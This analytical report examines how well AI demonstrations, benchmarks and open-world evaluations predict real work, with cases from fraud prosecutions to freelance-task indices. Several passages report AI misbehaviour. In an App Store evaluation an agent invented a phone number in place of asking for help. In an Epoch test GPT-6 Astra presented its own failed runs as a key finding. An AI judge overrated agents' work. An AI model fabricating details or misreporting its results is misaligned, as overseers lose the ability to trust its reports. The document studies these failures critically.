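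The announcement also made the week's work sound more self-contained than it was. Lin had started the browser as a personal project in November. The research project took about three weeks, and the week in the announcement was roughly its longest uninterrupted run. Nobody steered the agents during a run, but Lin had all along been improving the system that coordinated them. The million lines of code were weak evidence too. On 27 January Willison (2026) described another basic browser, which one engineer had built with a single agent in three days and 20,000 lines.

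Some people mistook Cursor's browser for a finished product. embedding-shapes concluded that the agents had produced nothing that worked, but that was wrong within three days. Much of the press did not report either correction. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* presented the browser as working, and Goldman's article, published a week after the failed builds became public, did not mention them.

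The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems, which Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, wrote on X that the company's model GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. GPT-5 had in fact found papers in which mathematicians had already solved the problems. Bloom, who called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", had listed them as open only because he did not know of a solution.

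Weil deleted his post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also publicised the results, said he had meant only that the model had found solutions in the literature. This was useful, because a solution can go unnoticed for decades in an old paper that uses different terms, but it was much less than solving the problems. AI systems have since solved some of the problems that really were open.

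Weil left out the mathematicians who wrote the proofs, much as González left out the men who turned the ship's paddle wheels in Barcelona. Rubió y Ors did not correct González until 24 years later. Bloom was able to correct Weil almost immediately because he knew the list better than anyone and was reading the same social network.

### Where optimism becomes fraud

Some investors never ask for a demonstration. iLearningEngines, which sold AI software for training staff and automating office work, listed on the US stock market in April 2024 after reporting revenue of about $420 million for the previous year. That August, Hindenburg Research, which profited when shares in companies it criticised fell, alleged that most of the revenue was fake. iLearningEngines filed for bankruptcy before the end of the year. In April 2026 federal prosecutors charged its former leaders with inventing customers,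 but they have yet to prove this in court.

These investors needed to call some of the customers. Watching the software would not have protected them, because a program can run perfectly and still have no buyers.

Nisli, a lawyer who has studied cases of exaggerated claims about AI, explains that the SEC relies on rules it has used for decades, chiefly Section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 and Rule 10b-5 under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. American law has no special offence of exaggerating what AI can do. The rules forbid false statements and misleading omissions in the sale of shares and other securities, whether the company is private or listed. The falsehood must be material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. Under Rule 10b-5 the SEC must also show that the person knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, though carelessness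 is enough for parts of Section 17(a).

A founder can therefore make hopeful forecasts but must describe the present truthfully. "We expect to automate most orders next year" is a forecast, which is usually lawful if the founder believes it and does not hide facts that undermine it. "Our software completes 93 per cent of orders" is a claim about the present, which company records can prove or disprove. By this test, Dostert's forecast of translation within five years would have been allowed, even though it was badly wrong. In August 2026 a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman, the founder of a cryptocurrency company, of fraud for telling investors that its automatic trading platform was already running, as Law360 reported in *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud*.

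A demonstration can itself be part of a fraud. The SEC counts the engineers on standby and the VIP list as deceptive conduct, in addition to what Saniger said and wrote. If a court agrees, a founder could break the law with a rigged demonstration even if everything said during it was true.

Quinn Emanuel and Nisli describe several cases in which the claimed AI was missing or did not do what investors had heard.

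| Company and year of charges | What investors or clients heard | What the authorities said | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia, 2024 | It used AI to predict which companies would succeed | It did not have the capability it advertised | $225,000 penalty, with no admission |
| Global Predictions, 2024 | It was the "first regulated AI financial advisor" | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, with no admission |
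| Kubient, 2024 | Its AI had found far more advertising fraud than rival products | It had analysed no real data | The former chief executive pleaded guilty and received a year and a day in prison |
| PGI Global, 2025 | An AI platform traded currencies for its members | No such platform existed | The founder received 20 years in prison |
| Nate, 2025 | Its AI completed purchases without people | People placed nearly all the orders | The founder pleaded not guilty |

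These cases were fairly easy to bring because the authorities could point to a claimed capability that did not exist. The law is less clear about exaggeration. Suppose a company automates 70 per cent of its orders and tells investors that it automates "nearly all" of them. The company might argue that it was excluding unusual orders, or orders from shops it did not yet support. Saniger attached similar conditions to his own answer of 93 to 97 per cent. He excluded failed credit cards and out-of-stock items, and assumed a mix of users who represented the whole world. If the SEC is right that people were placing virtually every order, those conditions cannot justify his figure. A founder whose software placed most of the orders would have a much better defence.

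Quinn Emanuel consider Nate the first case of its kind to head for trial instead of settling, so it may give companies a better idea of what they can legally claim, but it will not make misleading claims easier to detect. Nisli points out that the SEC does not routinely review what private companies tell wealthy investors when raising money, so a fraud can go unnoticed until an investor or employee complains.

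The securities rules also protect only people who buy securities. A driver who paid for Tesla's package after watching the video, or an insurer that bought a claims agent after an impressive four-minute demonstration, would have to rely on consumer law, general fraud law or the contract.

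## What does one successful run prove?

A demonstration can mislead people even when nobody has hidden a worker, cut the footage or lied about the results. The insurer that watched a firm's AI agent settle a burst-pipe claim may have seen exactly what happened and could still draw the wrong conclusion.

If someone says that a machine cannot do a task, one genuine success proves them wrong, however many failures came before it. But it shows much less about how often the machine will succeed. A system that works one time in twenty will sometimes work in a demonstration. By the usual 95 per cent standard, one success in a single trial rules out only success rates below 5 per cent. The run also does not show what another success would cost or whether the machine would work anywhere else.

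### From the test to the use

On 17 July 1984 millions of people watched on television as a driverless train hit a steel flask at 100 miles an hour. Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board carried used nuclear fuel by rail in flasks like this one and wanted to show that they would survive an accident. The train weighed 239 tons, according to the National Railway Museum's *Operation Smash Hit*. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *A look back at 1984 U.K. spent fuel flask test* (2020) reports that the flask had been pressurised to 100 pounds per square inch and lost only 0.29 pounds per square inch. The board's chairman, Sir Walter Marshall, told the cameras that if this did not convince people, "they're not going to be convinced by anything". The sociologists Collins and Pinch (2002) open their account of the crash in *Crash!* with his words.

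Harry Collins distinguishes experiments, which people run to find out something they don't know, from displays, which they put on to convince an audience of something they think they already know. The board's engineers had spent about four years on the flasks and run more than a hundred tests on models and components, so they had good reason to expect the result. For them the crash was a display, though it probably looked like an experiment on television. The earlier tests, which hardly anyone watched, were better evidence because they included dropping and crushing as well as a collision. A viewer worried about a long fire in a tunnel learned almost nothing from the crash.

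Trevor Pinch held that tests are to technology as experiments are to science (Marres and Stark, 2020, *Put to the Test*). Engineers test a machine to learn how it will behave in use, but the result is a guide only if the test resembles use in the ways that matter, and somebody has to judge whether it does. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie examined this judgement in a 1989 study of American nuclear missiles. The military tested the missiles' accuracy by firing them from California to the Marshall Islands in the Pacific, but in a war they would have flown north towards the Soviet Union. MacKenzie observed that people routinely accept most test results as fact. He argued that logic and reality are not enough to explain this acceptance, which also depends on recognised experts agreeing about what counts as an adequate test.

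Marres and Stark object that this approach is meant to explain why people trust tests, at a time when many people no longer trust the experts who run them. MacKenzie's argument also doesn't imply that all judgements of similarity are equally good, because later use can show that one was wrong.

*Ballistic Missile Defence and the Politics of Testing* (Spinardi, 2008) describes tests of the American system for shooting down nuclear missiles. Its interceptors are meant to destroy a warhead in space by colliding with it. Two early programmes hit the target in two flights out of six, which showed that such a collision was possible. In these and later tests, however, the defenders usually knew what the target was, when it would come and from where. Most tests used decoys that were easy to tell from the warhead, or no decoys at all. Paul Kaminski, a senior Pentagon official in the 1990s, said the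 next step was to hit targets "routinely under stressful operational conditions".

The interceptors hit their targets in four tests in a row in 2001 and 2002. In the next test, in December 2002, vibration broke a pin in a circuit and the interceptor failed. Earlier flights had not revealed the weakness because engineers had used foam to reduce the vibration. A careful observer could have reported every hit truthfully and still not learned that the interceptor might break without the foam.

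A failed test has to be interpreted as carefully as a successful one. In January 2000 an interceptor missed because of a fault in the plumbing that cooled its heat sensor. The miss was weak evidence that interceptors can't hit warheads, but that interceptor would still have failed to protect a city.

People can agree about what happened in a test and still disagree about how closely it resembled real conditions. In May 2017 an interceptor hit its target, only the second success in five tests since 2010. The director of the Missile Defense Agency called the test "exactly the scenario" he would expect in a real attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American research and campaigning group, replied in *May 2017 Missile Defense Test Was Not Held Under Real-World Conditions* that the agency had simplified the test to improve its chances. The operators knew roughly when and where the target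 would take off.

Making a test more realistic is not always simple, either. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new aircraft engine, engineers must fire dead birds into it while it runs at high power. *Epistemological Chicken* (Downer, 2009) reports that the birds travel at 200 knots, and that critics want 250 or more because aircraft can fly that fast at low altitude. The FAA answers that faster birds would be easier on the blades. Downer finds that both sides ultimately rely on untested assumptions. Critics also doubt that a volley of 16 small birds represents a flock, since one airliner left 430 dead starlings on a runway in Dallas. But aircraft routinely take in birds with hardly any trouble, and that record is better evidence of safety than the tests are.

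### How far should one success change a buyer's mind?

Suppose a travel company is considering buying an AI agent that rebooks passengers after a cancelled flight. **Reliability** is the share of attempts that succeed when people use a system repeatedly. For simplicity, assume that every rebooking agent is either reliable, succeeding on 95 per cent of attempts, or fragile, succeeding on 10 per cent. From experience, the company thinks one agent in five is reliable. It picks a passenger and tests the agent once, and the rebooking succeeds.

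Imagine 100 agents facing this test. Of the 20 reliable ones, 19 would pass. Of the 80 fragile ones, 8 would pass by luck. So 19 of the 27 that pass are reliable, and the company should now think there is about a 70 per cent chance that it has found a good one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

chance of reliable = (0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 0.70

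That is a big change from 20 per cent, so it would be a mistake to dismiss a single success as an anecdote.

Suppose the seller ran the agent twenty times before the meeting and brought a recording of the best run. This is **selection**, showing the successful runs and leaving out the failures. A fragile agent has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, chance of failing all twenty times, so it gives the seller at least one good recording 88 per cent of the time. A reliable agent almost always does. Of the 100 agents, all 20 reliable ones and about 70 of the fragile ones would produce a good recording. The chance that an agent with a good recording is reliable is therefore 20 out of 90, or 22 per cent. The recording raises the company's estimate by only two percentage points, even though it may look identical to the live run.

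| What the company sees | Chance that the agent is reliable |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 20% |
| One success, on a run the company chose | 70% |
| One success, the best of twenty runs | 22% |
| One success, with an even chance that it was the best of twenty | 33% |
| Two successes in a row, on runs the company chose | 96% |
| One failure, on a run the company chose | 1% |

A buyer who merely suspects selection should discount the success heavily, as the 33 per cent figure shows. A second run that the company chooses is much stronger evidence than a more impressive first run. In this example, one failure is stronger evidence than one success, because a reliable agent fails only one time in twenty. The failure would be weaker evidence if the airline's website was down.

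Real agents don't come in two types, and a buyer rarely has a well-founded starting estimate. The example also makes the two types easy to tell apart. A single success favoured the travel company's reliable agent by a factor of 9.5. The insurer's two possible agents had error rates of one claim in fifty and one in 5,000, so one success favoured the better agent by a factor of only 1.02. To get evidence as strong as the travel company's, the insurer would have to see about 113 claims in a row go through without a mistake.

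### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that succeeds on 70 per cent of attempts can seem excellent or useless, depending on what its users need. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt and the attempts are independent, then in *k* attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

chance of success every time = *p*ᵏ

If *p* is 0.7, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is over 99.9 per cent, but the chance of eight successes is about 6 per cent. One success may be enough for a programmer who can run the agent eight times, check each answer automatically and keep one that works. A travel company rebooking eight stranded passengers needs all eight attempts to work, because it can't go back and choose a better itinerary for a passenger after the plane has left.

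These figures are correct only if the attempts are independent. If the agent instead always succeeded with 70 per cent of passengers and always failed with the rest, perhaps because it could not handle tickets that involve two airlines, trying again would not help. For a passenger chosen at random, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts would be 70 per cent, and so would the chance of eight successes. A demonstration with one passenger would not show whether the agent fails in this way or at random.

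Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, gave seven leading models 36 long research and development tasks and found that performance on the same task differed substantially from run to run. Results can also depend on the setting. Ullrich, Su and colleagues point out in *OpenApps* that tests of agents that operate apps usually use one fixed copy of each app, while real users will have versions with different designs and content. An agent that succeeds eight times out of eight on the fixed copy may still fail on a version where a button is in a different place.

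Long tasks add another difficulty because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and any mistake ruins the job, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To finish 95 per cent of such jobs, it could make only about one mistake in every 1,950 steps.

This calculation often underestimates how many jobs an agent will finish, because an agent can notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrected nine out of ten errors, only one step in a thousand would leave a lasting error, and it would finish about 90 per cent of the jobs. So an agent's ability to correct its errors may matter more than how often it makes them.

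Compounding also makes a success on a long task more informative than a success on a short one. An agent that got each step right 95 per cent of the time, and could not repair mistakes, would complete a 100-step task only about once in 170 attempts. If a buyer sees an agent complete such a task on a run that nobody selected, the agent is very likely either more accurate than that or good at recovering from mistakes.

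### An agent publishes an iPhone app

Developers usually measure and compare AI systems with a **benchmark**, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmarks can both overstate and understate what AI systems can do.

A benchmark can make a system look more capable than it is, because developers can train on any task defined precisely enough for a computer to score. Test questions, or close copies of them, often end up in the training data. Benchmarks also leave out many of the difficulties of real work, such as vague instructions and unexpected changes.

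But a benchmark can also make a system look worse than it is. An agent that could do the rest of a task may fail because a website shows it a CAPTCHA, a puzzle designed to keep out bots. A person could solve the puzzle and let the agent carry on, but nobody can do that for hundreds of tasks every time a new model comes out. Evaluators also can't afford to repeat a task hundreds of times if each attempt costs thousands of dollars, so they choose cheaper and simpler tasks, which may never show what the best systems can do.

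Kapoor and colleagues propose adding **open-world evaluations**, which give an AI system one or a few long, real tasks and judge it by closely examining what it did. People may step in when something unrelated to the ability being tested blocks the agent. For their first evaluation, they asked an agent to make a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which includes security certificates, a privacy policy, screenshots and Apple's review.

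The agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model inside OpenClaw, a program that lets a model operate a computer for days. The team gave it a virtual Mac and accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. Setting this up took about eight hours of human work and $50. Two rehearsals, which ended before anything was submitted to Apple, helped the team fix faults in the setup.

In about 45 minutes the agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, put a privacy policy online, filled in the forms and submitted the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000, but only $25 went on building and submitting the app, and the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied. Partway through the wait, without prompting, the agent handed the checks to subagents and shortened its daily notes, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

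People had to intervene five times. Four were due to Apple's rules or a crash of OpenClaw, and the team counted only the fifth as avoidable. That time, the agent had lost track of login details it had been given earlier and asked for help, then found another way in. This is a fair way to count when measuring capability, but a company that wanted to leave the agent running unattended would have to count all five, because somebody had to be there each time.

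The logs also showed a problem that Apple had missed. When a form had a field for a phone number, the agent invented a number, using digits reserved for fiction, instead of asking the team. The team had told the agent it would be judged on avoidable requests for help, and they think this may have encouraged it to make something up. The finished app had visible faults too. Its sound switch did nothing, and its App Store screenshot was badly formatted.

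The app got through, but a business also needs to know what the agent will invent on the next form, which might be a tax return. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that evaluators have to study patterns of behaviour across many runs to answer questions like this. The paper also discusses the objection that "a win is a win": if an agent finds a shortcut that works, the shortcut is part of its capability. That is a reasonable case for overlooking what the agent invented if the only question is whether it can get an app approved.

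### Is a sample of one unscientific?

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an open-world evaluation usually has a sample of one, follows no standard procedure and is hard for anyone else to reproduce. They accept that nobody can remove these limits completely. But they argue that evaluators need a large sample to measure average performance, not to find out what the best systems can do with enough money and some help. Something that works today only under favourable conditions may soon be common, and one success can give institutions time to prepare.

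The reply is convincing for only some decisions. The team warned Apple four weeks before publishing, because spammers might use agents to submit apps in large numbers. Spammers don't need a reliable agent. At $25 a submission, even if only one in four got through, each published app would cost about $100, plus whatever the spammer spent on checking for replies. One success was therefore a good reason for Apple to start preparing. But a company that had promised its customers an app by Friday would need to know how often the agent succeeds, and Kapoor and colleagues concede that a single success is weak evidence of how a typical attempt would go. They also warn against using such tests to rank models, because results may vary more between runs of the same agent than between different agents.

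Selection seems to have been a minor problem in this case. The rehearsals never reached Apple, so the published run was not the best of several submissions, and the team released the full logs. But the team also chose the task, a simple app that Apple's reviewers had no serious objections to, so the run doesn't show how the agent would have handled a rejection. An evaluator who tries several kinds of task and writes up only the successful one can mislead readers as badly as a seller with twenty recordings, even if everything in the report is true.

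### Which claim is the run supposed to test?

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that a team of Claude agents had written a C compiler from scratch. A compiler translates human-readable code into instructions that a processor can carry out, and much of the world's basic software is written in C. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the work took two weeks and cost about $20,000. The compiler passed 99 per cent of a demanding set of tests designed for GCC, a long-established free compiler. It could also compile the core of the Linux operating system and the video game *Doom*.

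Enthusiasts saw months of expert engineering done in days, while critics found the result poor compared with what a good compiler engineer would produce. The compiler's output was less efficient than GCC's, even with GCC's optimisations switched off. Once the code reached about 100,000 lines, fixing one fault tended to break something that had worked before. The first problem a user filed on the project's public page was that "hello world", the simple program beginners traditionally write first, did not compile.

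Both groups were describing the same compiler accurately, but they were testing different claims.

| Claim | What the run shows |
|---|---|
| AI agents can write a C compiler that compiles Linux | True, because they did it |
| They could do it again for about $20,000 | Plausible, but one run cannot show how often |
| Programmers could use this compiler in place of GCC | False for most purposes, because the compiled programs are less efficient |
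| The agents could go on improving it | Doubtful, because their repairs had started to cause new faults |

Kapoor and colleagues attribute much of the confusion about the compiler and Cursor's browser to uncertainty about what each project was meant to measure. They think both projects gave strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-specified task, but weaker evidence that the resulting software is good enough for professional use.

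The person running a test can also benefit from leaving the claim vague. In September 2006, after almost four years without a successful interception, the US Missile Defense Agency launched an interceptor at a target and hit it. Spinardi reports that the agency had advertised the flight as a test of its sensors, not an attempt to hit the target, because it feared criticism, lacked confidence in the technology, or both. A miss would therefore not have counted as a failure, but the agency could still count the hit as a success.

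## How much of what AI shows in tests carries over to paid work?

Benchmarks don't test whether a client or an employer would accept a piece of work, so several research groups have given AI systems real jobs and asked people to judge the results by the standards they would apply to a paid professional. The best systems still fail most of these jobs. Yet engineers have used AI to finish some very large software projects in days or months, so the question is what those projects had that the failed jobs lacked.

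### Work at a research group

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, tested models on the work its own staff do. In the round it published in October 2026, six leading models each worked on 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research planning (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

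*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of Epoch's requirements on average. All of this work would have been rejected or sent back for changes if a human employee had handed it in. Hong and colleagues warn that 65 per cent does not mean the models are two-thirds of the way to doing the job, because they may have met the easier requirements first.

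One of the harder requirements was to run a pilot experiment and interpret it. GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was studying, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who read only the finished report might well have believed that finding.

In November, Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. In October, GPT-6 Astra had led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but they did equally well at Epoch's work. An employer choosing between two strong models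 would have learned little from the index either time.

Some of the 17-point gap may be luck. In a test of 11 tasks, a model that scores 90 per cent instead of 40 on one task raises its average by about 4.5 points. About four such lucky runs would produce the whole gap.

Two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, so Epoch could not have saved effort by having them mark the results.

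Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so the researchers dropped that task from the evaluation, and Epoch now partly automates it. Dropping tasks that models have mastered keeps the test difficult but lowers the average score, so the 65 per cent slightly understates how much of Epoch's work the models could do.

Epoch has also tested whether models can invent a new method, the most open-ended job. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked models to find a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test used one paper from one field, and a different paper might have been easier to match.

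### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it from projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including product designs, floor plans, animations, audio and web apps. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* counts 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The typical project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200, according to Scale AI. Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and count it as a success if a client would find it at least as good.

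When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 38 projects, or 15.8 per cent, by mid-2026. Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 20 and GPT-5.5 on 15. Anthropic has since released better versions of Fable, so the best rate today is probably higher.

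Some of the improvement came from the test setup. The researchers gave the newer models a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional applications, and up to 24 hours per project. They also added a second agent to criticise the work, because agents tend to rate their own work too highly. A company that used the same model but only typed in the client's request might get a much lower success rate.

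Suppose a design studio lets an agent try each project first. A person needs *H* hours to do the project and *C* hours to check the agent's attempt, and the attempt is acceptable with probability *q*. If a failed attempt is useless, the person then has to do the whole project anyway, so the studio spends this many hours on average:

*C* + (1 − *q*)*H*

This is less than *H* only if *C* is less than *qH*. For an 11.5-hour project and a success rate of 2.5 per cent, the check has to take less than 17 minutes. At 15.8 per cent, the studio can spend up to an hour and 49 minutes on it, which is enough to open and inspect the files properly.

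If the studio can repair a failed attempt in half the time it would take to start again, it could spend more than six and a half hours on checking and still save time. So the kind of failure may matter more to the studio than the success rate. Scale AI found that, among the failed projects of earlier models, 45.6 per cent were of poor quality, 35.7 per cent were incomplete and 17.6 per cent had faulty files, with some projects in more than one group. A designer might be able to finish a video that stops too early, but would probably throw away a childish drawing.

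Running the agent also costs money, and the researchers allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 per project. If it earned $200 for each success, it would bring in an average of about $32 per attempt. Even at $600, the average project value, it would bring in only about $95 per attempt. Many attempts will have cost less than the limit, and AI prices tend to fall, but in mid-2026 a studio could easily have lost money on an agent that could do the work.

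### Why people still have to check

Checking is expensive, so the researchers tried to automate it. They built an AI judge to open both sets of files and assess whether a client would accept the agent's work, and adjusted it until its success rates for earlier models matched those found by people. Then they used it on two models that they hadn't used to adjust it.

| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
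|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | About 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as people did, so a researcher could use it to see which model is better. But a buyer who relied on it would have expected about three times as many usable results from GPT-5.5 as people found.

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan, a 3D model and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture made with an image generator, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Anyone who opened the model would have seen the problem, but an AI judge that struggles to operate 3D software may never open it. The Center for AI Safety concludes that the judge had the same weaknesses as the agents it was judging. Better AI models may make this problem worse for a while if they learn to produce convincing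 pictures before sound 3D models.

The length of a project was a poor guide to its difficulty for agents. Their success rates on the index stayed level or rose slightly as the human working time increased. In programming, agents generally do worse on longer jobs, as we would expect if errors accumulate with every step. Agents finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly. A buyer therefore can't assume that an agent that can handle a two-day project can also handle a two-hour project of another kind.

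### Are programmers faster with AI?

Most people who use AI in paid work still do part of the job themselves, so an employer needs to know whether they get more done with it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this with 16 experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, according to a passage Willison quotes. Afterwards, the programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster.

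The trial ran from February to June 2025 with tools that are now far out of date, so it provides little evidence about today's models. It still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI tools help or hinder their own work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers. *AI coding tools and productivity* reports that the ten who came back from the first trial were 18 per cent faster with AI, and that the 47 new ones were 4 per cent faster, though the 4 per cent could have been chance. But METR (2026) considers these results unreliable, mainly because many programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI.

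An invented example shows how much this could matter. Of 100 programmers, 50 save 40 per cent of their time with AI and the other 50 save nothing, so the average saving is 20 per cent. If 40 of the first group refuse to join the trial, only ten of the 60 participants benefit, and the average saving in the trial is less than 7 per cent.

METR thinks AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of the size of the increase, in a passage quoted in Birchtree's *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*. Programmers' refusals to work without AI are also a kind of evidence that it helps, since people rarely insist on keeping a tool they find useless. But the programmers in the first trial liked their tools too, even though the trial found that AI made them slower.

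METR then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work by a factor of only 1.4 to 2. Both figures are the workers' own guesses, but the gap between them makes sense, because AI makes it quick to do things that were barely worth doing before, such as building a chart nobody had asked for.

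Writing code faster is also less useful if nobody wants to maintain the result. Most coding benchmarks run automated tests, and a program can pass these and still be hard to maintain. For example, an agent asked to fix a wrong date in one report might correct only that report and leave the faulty calculation that affects the others. The test for that report would pass, but a careful maintainer would reject the change.

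FrontierCode, an evaluation from the AI company Cognition, is meant to account for this by holding agents to the standards of a working codebase. On its hardest tasks, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 5.7, according to Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained*. Anthropic, which makes Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, reported the figures. The models rank in the same order as on the Remote Labor Index, where Fable 5 also scored about twice as much as Opus 4.8.

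METR's researchers are finding models harder to assess in general. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

### Large projects that worked

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a web browser. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), its creator, Jarred Sumner, describes moving its code, about 535,000 lines, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The move took 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Reading that much code at a line a second would take 149 hours, or thirteen and a half hours a day for all 11 days, so one person could not have checked it all by eye.

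Success is easy to define for a rewrite, because the new program should do what the old one did. Bun already had a large collection of tests, most of them small JavaScript programs that work the same way whatever language Bun is written in. Sumner also knew the program better than anyone and could tell which failures mattered. And Bun had users who would complain if their software stopped working.

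Cursor's web browser had no such users, so nobody depended on its latest version working. Carlini's C compiler had an excellent set of tests but no users until its release, when a user quickly found a basic fault. Good tests are valuable, but users try things that the test writers never thought of.

GitHub rebuilt the program that runs its Copilot coding agent. The newsletter Engineer's Codex, in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (2026), reports that this produced more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work with support from a team, and estimated that the AI cost about $120,000. The engineer also estimated that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Nobody can check that estimate, because no team did the job without AI, but even if it is double the true figure, the saving was large. GitHub also had a working version to compare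 with the new one, and customers who used the program every day.

In the third project, announced in October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem reported that Claude had mathematically proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible* explains that Claude sometimes had to fix bugs before a property was true. A separate program checks every step of such a proof, so unlike the AI judge of freelance work, it won't accept one that merely looks right.

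The checker does not test whether the property is worth proving, though. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, can never crash with a memory error. The proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and only inputs up to a set size. The library could still give wrong answers. Anthropic compares this work with the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, which took people 20 person-years. But they proved something much stronger, that seL4's code does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs are correct and useful, but the comparison overstates what they show.

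All three accounts involve companies with a commercial interest in AI coding tools. Anthropic sells Claude and has owned Bun since December 2025, and GitHub sells Copilot. Engineers also seldom write up failed rewrites, so these cases can't show how often such projects succeed, but they do show that some succeed at a scale that would have seemed unrealistic in early 2025.

### Three trials of AI tutors

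Schools and universities provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers there can give an AI tool to some groups of students and not others. Three randomised trials of AI tutors were published in 2026, with conflicting results.

| Where | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Schools in Sierra Leone | Teachers led sessions with Google's Gemini tutor for eight weeks | Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations |
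| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | Students had Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor | Small gains, much like those without the tutor |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Some sections of a course had access to a tutor | Final grades fell by 0.37 standard deviations |

A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, and a loss of 0.37 would move them down to about the 36th.

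In *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, Google DeepMind reported a gain of more than a year of typical progress, with the strongest students gaining most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low found that students in Tennessee seldom used the AI tutor, which is probably why it made so little difference. A demonstration of the tutor explaining fractions perfectly would not have shown a school whether its students would use it.

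The university result is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues' *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* compared sections of the same course, so differences in course difficulty can't account for the drop. Perhaps students relied on the tutor instead of thinking for themselves and then struggled in the exam, but that is a guess.

The trials cannot isolate the effect of having a teacher lead the session, because the tutors, the students' ages and the measures of success all differed. But a capable tutor is clearly not enough on its own. Results depend on the tool, teacher, timetable and students together, so a school that buys only the tool may get a different result from the one it read about.

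### What predicts carry-over?

Some features of a job make success in a test more likely to carry over to paid work, but the evidence is much better for some features than for others.

| Feature | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the result is reliable and much cheaper than producing it | The proofs and the Bun rewrite had automatic checks; an AI judge misjudged freelance work | Strong |
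| The job has a clear definition of success | Epoch's models did better at coding and data analysis than at open-ended research | Fairly strong, but mostly from one employer |
| Intended users will actually use the tool | Students in Tennessee seldom did | Strong as a requirement, but use alone does not guarantee a benefit |
| An expert is in charge | Bun and GitHub both had one | Plausible, but nobody tried the same projects without one |
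| The job is short | Helps in programming, but not across freelance work | Weak outside programming |
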